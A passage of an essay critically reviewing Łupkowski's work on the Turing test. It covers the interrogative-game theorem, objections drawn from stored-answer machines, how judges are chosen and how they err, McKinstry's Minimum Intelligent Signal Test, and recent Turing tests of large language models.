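*Turing Interrogative Games* presents the result as a problem for the adequacy of the Turing test. If the language is rich enough, every machine, "even a thinking one", loses some game and thus an instance of the Turing test. If the language is less rich, a machine may win, but its success need not be a convincing argument that it thinks. In the 2025 paper Łupkowski uses the name "The Trap" for the problem that, with a rich language, a stubborn enough interrogator always beats a machine, whether or not the machine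 thinks.

Turing had allowed that a thinking machine might fail his test, so that possibility alone is not much of an objection. A test that no machine could ever pass would be more worrying, because it could never provide evidence that a machine thinks. But the theorem does not rule out passing, because a machine can win any number of games that end before the fatal round. Łupkowski acknowledged in 2010 that a machine could succeed in a test of fixed length. His later statement that a machine using a question-resolving algorithm "is not able to win" a Turing Interrogative Game is therefore too strong. The theorem is also compatible with work such as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, since real tests come to an end.

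The claim about poorer languages is more plausible, but it has little to do with how rich the language is. A win in a poorer language may be unconvincing because a complete set of algorithms might produce all the right answers. But every machine in these games works by algorithms, including any that think. If using algorithms were enough to make a win unconvincing, no win in any language would be evidence of thought. A better question is what kind of algorithm the machine uses, which Łupkowski's abductive argument already requires us to ask.

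The theorem also applies to human players if they think by algorithms. In the 2010 book, Łupkowski points out that his "machine" is any cognitive system, artificial or natural, that uses only algorithmic methods. He concludes that the test is suited to separating such systems from those that go beyond algorithms, and that it makes little sense to describe it as separating people from machines. Even this seems to overstate what the test can do, because a person whose mind did go beyond algorithms would still get tired and make mistakes, and one mistake is enough to lose.

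Łupkowski notes that nobody can say in advance how long it will take to expose a machine. Worse, an interrogator who is questioning a human can never safely stop, because the respondent could still be a machine that has not yet been asked the question that would expose it.

The interrogator cannot tell a machine that will never answer from one that needs another minute. If the interrogator sets a deadline, slow players lose along with those that would have computed forever, but without a deadline the round may never end. An interrogator therefore needs more than persistence to win, despite what Łupkowski says about stubborn interrogators. In the halting example, the interrogator may not know which answer is correct, since no algorithm can check all the answers.

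### Does the theorem reach stored-answer machines?

In 2010 Łupkowski wrote that the theorem does not apply directly to Block's, Lem's and Searle's machines, because these machines respond to whatever the judge says and are not simple systems of questions and answers. He claimed only that it raises doubts about whether the necessary algorithms could exist. In the 2025 paper he goes further, saying that the arguments rest on the mistaken idea that we could somehow arrive at a complete question-answer system and a procedure that always gives "expected, relevant answers".

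Block's argument needs only a finite table, even if the judge in his one-hour test asks whether particular programs halt. No program can answer every such question correctly, but only finitely many fit into an hour, and a table could contain the right answer to each of them. The people who write the table might not know those answers, but Block only needs the table to be possible.

For every length of test, then, there is a table large enough to pass. It doesn't follow that a single table could pass tests of every length, and the theorem rules out only a machine that does. We hardly need the theorem to see that Block's machine would lose a game longer than an hour, because its table has no replies beyond that point. Shieber (2007) gives a better reply to Block in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, because his objection to the size of the table applies even within the hour.

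The theorem looks more relevant to Lem's gramophone, which has answers to "all possible questions". If questions can be any length, there are infinitely many of them, and no finite collection of recordings can answer them all. An infinite collection could, but it could also include answers that no program can compute. The gramophone would then not be following an algorithm in Łupkowski's sense, and the theorem would not apply to it.

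A more basic difficulty is that the Turing Interrogative Game requires correct answers, while the Turing test requires humanlike ones. Turing's imagined respondent gets a sum wrong, which makes it more convincing in the Turing test but would make it lose the stricter game immediately. Damassino (2020), in *Questioning Turing test*, considers it a weakness that a machine can pass by being uncooperative in a human way. "I don't know" would be a normal reply to a question about program k, and any machine can produce it. Searle's rule book likewise has to match a native speaker of Chinese, who presumably can't solve the halting problem either.

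Łupkowski and Wiśniewski hold that every play of their game is an instance of the Turing test. That may be true in the sense that both involve a judge questioning a respondent. But the game and the test have different rules for winning, and a machine that loses the game by admitting ignorance may still pass the test.

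## Studies of human judges and what they imply for today's chatbots

The Turing test has no list of correct answers, so the outcome depends on how a judge interprets the replies. Ned Block complained in 1995 that Turing never said how to choose this judge. A leading expert on intelligent machines might know which problems machines get right and people get wrong, while a stupid judge "might think that a radio was intelligent". Łupkowski has returned to this complaint for years, first with a formal model and then with experiments.

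### Choosing a judge

Turing's rule that judges should not be experts on machines excludes Block's expert but not his fool. This gap began to matter in practice in 1991, when Hugh Loebner started his annual contest for conversational programs. Some entrants have admitted designing their programs around what they knew of that year's judges.

In his 2010 book, Łupkowski reviews several remedies. Loebner recommended journalists as judges because of their intelligence and curiosity. The organisers tried this in 1993, and programmers who had entered the contest criticised it. R. Garner wanted judges who were a representative sample of society. S. Watt drafted a protocol of 14 questions for judges to consider, such as whether the respondent shows common sense or credits other people with mental states. Łupkowski prefers Watt's idea but points out that it shifts the problem from choosing the judge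 to choosing the questions.

### A plan of questions

Łupkowski (2011), in *A Formal Approach to Exploring the Interrogator's Perspective in the Turing Test*, asks whether a judge could have a winning strategy. He supposes that the judge follows an erotetic search scenario, a tree-shaped plan of questions in which each answer determines what to ask next. In his example, somebody wants to know whether a program is open-source, and believes that it is if and only if its source code is public and users have permission to modify it. The first question is whether the code is public. If it isn't, the program is not open-source and the search ends. If it is, the next question is whether users have permission to modify it, and the answer determines whether the program is open-source.

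A logical relation links the questions in the plan. If the earlier question has a true answer and the starting beliefs are true, the new question must have a true answer too. Every possible answer to the new question must also narrow down the answers to the earlier one.

In the Turing test, the main question is whether the respondent is human, and the starting beliefs are the judge's ideas about what marks a human. Łupkowski considers two forms these ideas could take:

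- **Sufficient conditions.** Anyone who meets one of the conditions is human, and anyone who meets none of them is not. The judge can stop at the first success.
- **Necessary conditions.** A human meets every condition, and anyone who meets them all is human. The judge can stop at the first failure.

The judge keeps these questions private. Asking "Can you play chess?" would only get a claim in reply, so the judge sets a chess problem and considers whether a human would answer that way.

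According to a theorem of Wiśniewski's, if the main question has a true answer and all the starting beliefs are true, at least one path through the plan leads to the true answer. Łupkowski concludes that a judge who follows such a plan will identify the respondent correctly, provided the judge's beliefs are true, which he calls a very strong assumption. If the beliefs are false, the judge will still reach a verdict, but it may be wrong.

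The assumption is so strong that real judges will hardly ever satisfy it. A judge who uses sufficient conditions has to know of a reply that only a human could type, but none exists, because a machine can store any string of characters. A judge who uses necessary conditions needs a reply that every human would give, but people joke, misread questions and get bored. Łupkowski suggests that a real judge would do best to combine the two forms and decide what proportion of the answers has to be satisfactory. This is sensible, but it makes the result depend on probabilities, which his model leaves out.

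He also argues that the test's underlying weakness is our unclear criteria for being human, rather than its design. This seems only partly right, because whether the respondent is human is normally a clear question that anyone could settle by looking. The judge lacks knowledge of how people and machines differ in what they type. That knowledge also goes out of date, as it has for a judge who still expects machines to write stilted English.

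### Banana peels and coconut shells

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued that no computer could pass a rigorous Turing test that included "subcognitive" questions unless it had experienced the world as we have. Such questions draw on the largely unconscious network of associations that people build up over a lifetime. These associations show up in priming experiments, where people recognise the word "salt" faster after "pepper" than after "shoe". French proposed asking the respondent to rate "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear or a glamorous actress, or banana peels as musical instruments.

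In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied with a program that had no body and worked from text statistics. It used a search engine that indexed about 350 million English web pages. For the question about instruments, it counted the pages on which each object appeared within ten words of "musical instruments" and divided that count by the number of pages that mentioned the object. It rated the object with the lowest ratio 1 and the object with the highest ratio 10, and scaled the third object's rating in proportion.

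| Object | Pages near "musical instruments" | All pages | Ratio | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana peels | 1 | 2,998 | 0.00033 | 1 |
| Radios | 1,253 | 1,006,207 | 0.0012 | 4 |
| Coconut shells | 5 | 1,880 | 0.0027 | 10 |

The program also ranked "Flugly" as French had expected, worst for the actress and best for the teddy bear.

Turney gave himself one try at each question and fixed the scoring method before he searched. But he chose by hand how to turn each question into a search, and he compared the ratings with human opinion only in an informal survey. Some ratings rest on very little evidence. The 10 for coconut shells came from five pages, and the only page that linked the actress with a name like "Flugly" was about an advertising campaign for fluid milk. When he asked about smells, a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each scored 5 because his rule assigned 5 when the program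 found no relevant pages.

But French had claimed that something was impossible, so even a crude program counts against his claim. Turney's suggestion that writing preserves much of this unconscious knowledge has held up well, since today's language models learn mostly from text and can answer questions of this kind.

Łupkowski presented Turney's program as a counterargument to French in 2010. Oddly, in 2011 he still suggested using a profile of typical human answers to French's questions to guarantee that the judge identifies the player accurately. A machine that can match the profile would defeat this plan.

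### Can a test do without judges?

Chris McKinstry hoped to automate the judge's work. His Minimum Intelligent Signal Test uses only yes-or-no questions, which prevent evasive replies. The expected answer should be "yes" for about half of them. The machine's score is the percentage of its answers that match human ones, so it can do better or worse instead of simply passing or failing. From 2000 to 2005, McKinstry collected questions and answers from the public over the internet.

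Łupkowski and Jurowska (2019), in *The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test (MIST) as an Alternative*, examined whether the test's questions are easy for people and its results easy to judge. They put 50 questions from McKinstry's collection, such as "Are most cats furry?" and "Is Idaho in Europe?", to two groups online. In one group, 137 people answered yes or no. In the other, 126 people acted as judges, rating from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the collection's answer to each question, which the instructions attributed to a computer program.

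The researchers used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much the members of each group agreed with one another. This statistic is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.79 for the people who answered and 0.05 for the judges.

The judges' comments partly suggest what went wrong. Some did not know what SETI was, or said they would have to look it up. Others looked for complications in simple questions. One judge, told that Napoleon is dead, replied that a roommate's cat called Napoleon was doing well. Łupkowski and Jurowska conclude that people are more critical when they evaluate an answer than when they give one, and compare this with what happens in the Turing test and the Loebner contest.

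The gap between 0.79 and 0.05 probably exaggerates the difference. Two people are more likely to choose the same option out of two than out of five, and standard Fleiss' kappa treats ratings of 1 and 2 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Kappa can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same rating, because the agreement expected by chance is then high. This could have happened here, since almost all the answers shown to the judges were plainly right, but the paper doesn't report the raw agreement, which would help to settle it. The judges also rated whether they agreed with an answer, which is different from rating whether it seemed human.

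The result counts mainly against having people mark the answers. McKinstry wanted a computer to compare them with a store of human answers, and the 137 people who answered agreed strongly with one another, which supports that plan. Łupkowski and Jurowska say that the test does not eliminate the judge's bias but that automatic marking reduces it. Somebody still has to choose the questions and the people whose answers set the standard. Those choices matter because a question about Idaho may be harder for people in Poznań than for people in Chicago.

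More seriously, the questions may no longer be hard for machines. Łupkowski and Jurowska accept this, citing Turney's program and the victory of IBM's Watson in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They still call McKinstry's test the most promising alternative for practical use. The test might be useful for measuring a machine's common sense, but it is a poor way to tell machines from people if both can answer its questions easily.

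### Suspicious and unsuspecting judges

Judges' expectations can matter as much as their knowledge. Michael Mauldin's program ChatterBot did not do especially well in the 1993 Loebner contest, but players of TinyMUD, an online text adventure game, often took it for a person. They assumed that everyone in the game was human and gave the program the benefit of the doubt until it made a bad mistake. Mauldin called this an "unsuspecting" Turing test.

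Judges in the Loebner contest are in the opposite position. Łupkowski and Rybacka (2016), in *Non-cooperative Strategies of Players in the Loebner Contest*, studied transcripts from the contests of 2009 to 2012 and measured how uncooperative the judges and programs were. Łupkowski and Rybacka say, in a passage that Łupkowski and Jurowska quote, that the contest's biggest drawback is that the judge knows one respondent is a program and only has to decide which. A program can therefore hold a decent conversation and still lose, because it has to seem at least as human as its human rival.

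Łupkowski and Krajewska (2018), in *Immersion level and bot player identification in a multiplayer online game*, applied Mauldin's idea to World of Warships, in which teams of ships fight each other. Their 30 participants had never played it, but half played other games several times a week or more. Each participant fought for about ten minutes against a team of only bots or only people, then said which it was.

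The experienced players were right 73 per cent of the time and the casual players 53 per cent, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. The figure for the casual players is uncertain, because the table gives them seven mistakes and the text eight. The researchers had predicted that players who were more absorbed in the game would be worse at spotting bots, but the test they report compares experienced players with casual ones, so it barely tests that prediction.

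The experienced players recognised all seven human teams but only four of the eight bot teams, which is no better than chance. Part of their high score may come from a readiness to say "human". They were also more confident than the casual players, and were often surprised to learn that they had been wrong. Some participants took chaotic play as a sign of human opponents and others took it as a sign of bots, so in terms of the 2011 model they followed similar plans based on contradictory beliefs.

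### Language models take the test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run the best-known Turing tests of language models. In their 2024 experiment, each judge chatted for five minutes with a single respondent, as in the two-player game that Łupkowski prefers. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of games, the 1960s program ELIZA in 22 per cent, and real people in 67 per cent.

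Whether GPT-4 passed depends on the pass mark, which the two-player rules do not set. Judges took it for human well over 30 per cent of the time, the threshold many writers take from Turing's forecast, and they did no better than chance at identifying it. But they took real people for human more often, so GPT-4 fell short if a machine has to match the human rate.

The three-party experiment that Jones and Bergen released in 2025 has a clearer benchmark. Each judge spent five minutes talking to a person and a machine side by side, and then had to say which was the person. If judges cannot tell a machine from a human, they should pick the machine about half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 per cent of its games, Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent, ELIZA in 23 per cent and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in 21 per cent. Łupkowski and Rybacka had considered this kind of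 contest very hard for programs.

The researchers had told GPT-4.5 and Llama to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. With only basic instructions, their scores fell to 36 and 38 per cent. Turing's rules allow such tricks, but it is hard to believe that the persona made GPT-4.5 twice as intelligent. The difference supports Łupkowski's decision to treat the result as a score on a particular test, which he calls intelligence C. Companies have since released far more capable models, but these are not necessarily harder to spot, since judges may recognise them by answers that are too good.

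The judges also affected the scores. They were students and paid online participants, which fits Turing's request for non-experts. In nearly a quarter of ELIZA's games, they judged the 1960s program, rather than the person, to be the human. Many spent their five minutes on small talk. These results show little about how the same models would do against judges who had an hour and a list of searching questions, and they do not test French's claim about a rigorous examination.

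### What Łupkowski says about ChatGPT, and what follows from his view

In a footnote to the 2025 paper, Łupkowski writes that tools such as ChatGPT suit any use that calls for convincing, humanlike command of language, which is what the Turing test is about. He expects somebody to run the test with ChatGPT, and leaves open what psychological significance the results would have. Jones and Bergen had already released their 2024 results when the journal accepted his paper that June. In the footnote, Łupkowski does not explain what he means by "psychological significance" or say whether a chatbot that passed would be intelligent.

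Łupkowski's general position implies that a chatbot that passes the test counts as one of Turing's "Grade A" machines. By the rules he lists, the experiments of Jones and Bergen are genuine Turing tests, because they allowed any topic, used non-expert judges, collected many verdicts and included real people. He could object to the five-minute limit, since he denies that Turing's forecast set a rule, but he has no other length to propose. He therefore has little ground for refusing GPT-4.5 the label. He can still insist that the label be accompanied by details of who judged, for how long and with what questions. In this case the details should also include what the researchers told the model to pretend.

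In his view, the label would not make GPT-4.5 a thinking machine. In another note to the same paper, he likens Turing's approach to the philosopher Dieter Münch's 1990 proposal to reserve words such as "mind", "emotional state" and "intention" for human beings, but allow "cognition" and "cognitive states" for machines too. Under that convention, we could speak of a chatbot's cognitive states without saying it has a mind. But the convention is a decision about how to use words, and no test result could show that it was right.

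A chatbot does not pass the Turing test, as Łupkowski reconstructs it, just because somebody takes it for a person online or on a customer-service line. Like Mauldin's players, such people have no reason to ask probing questions, and usually nobody records how often they mistake real people for machines. Their mistakes may still matter a great deal to them and to whoever runs the chatbot.
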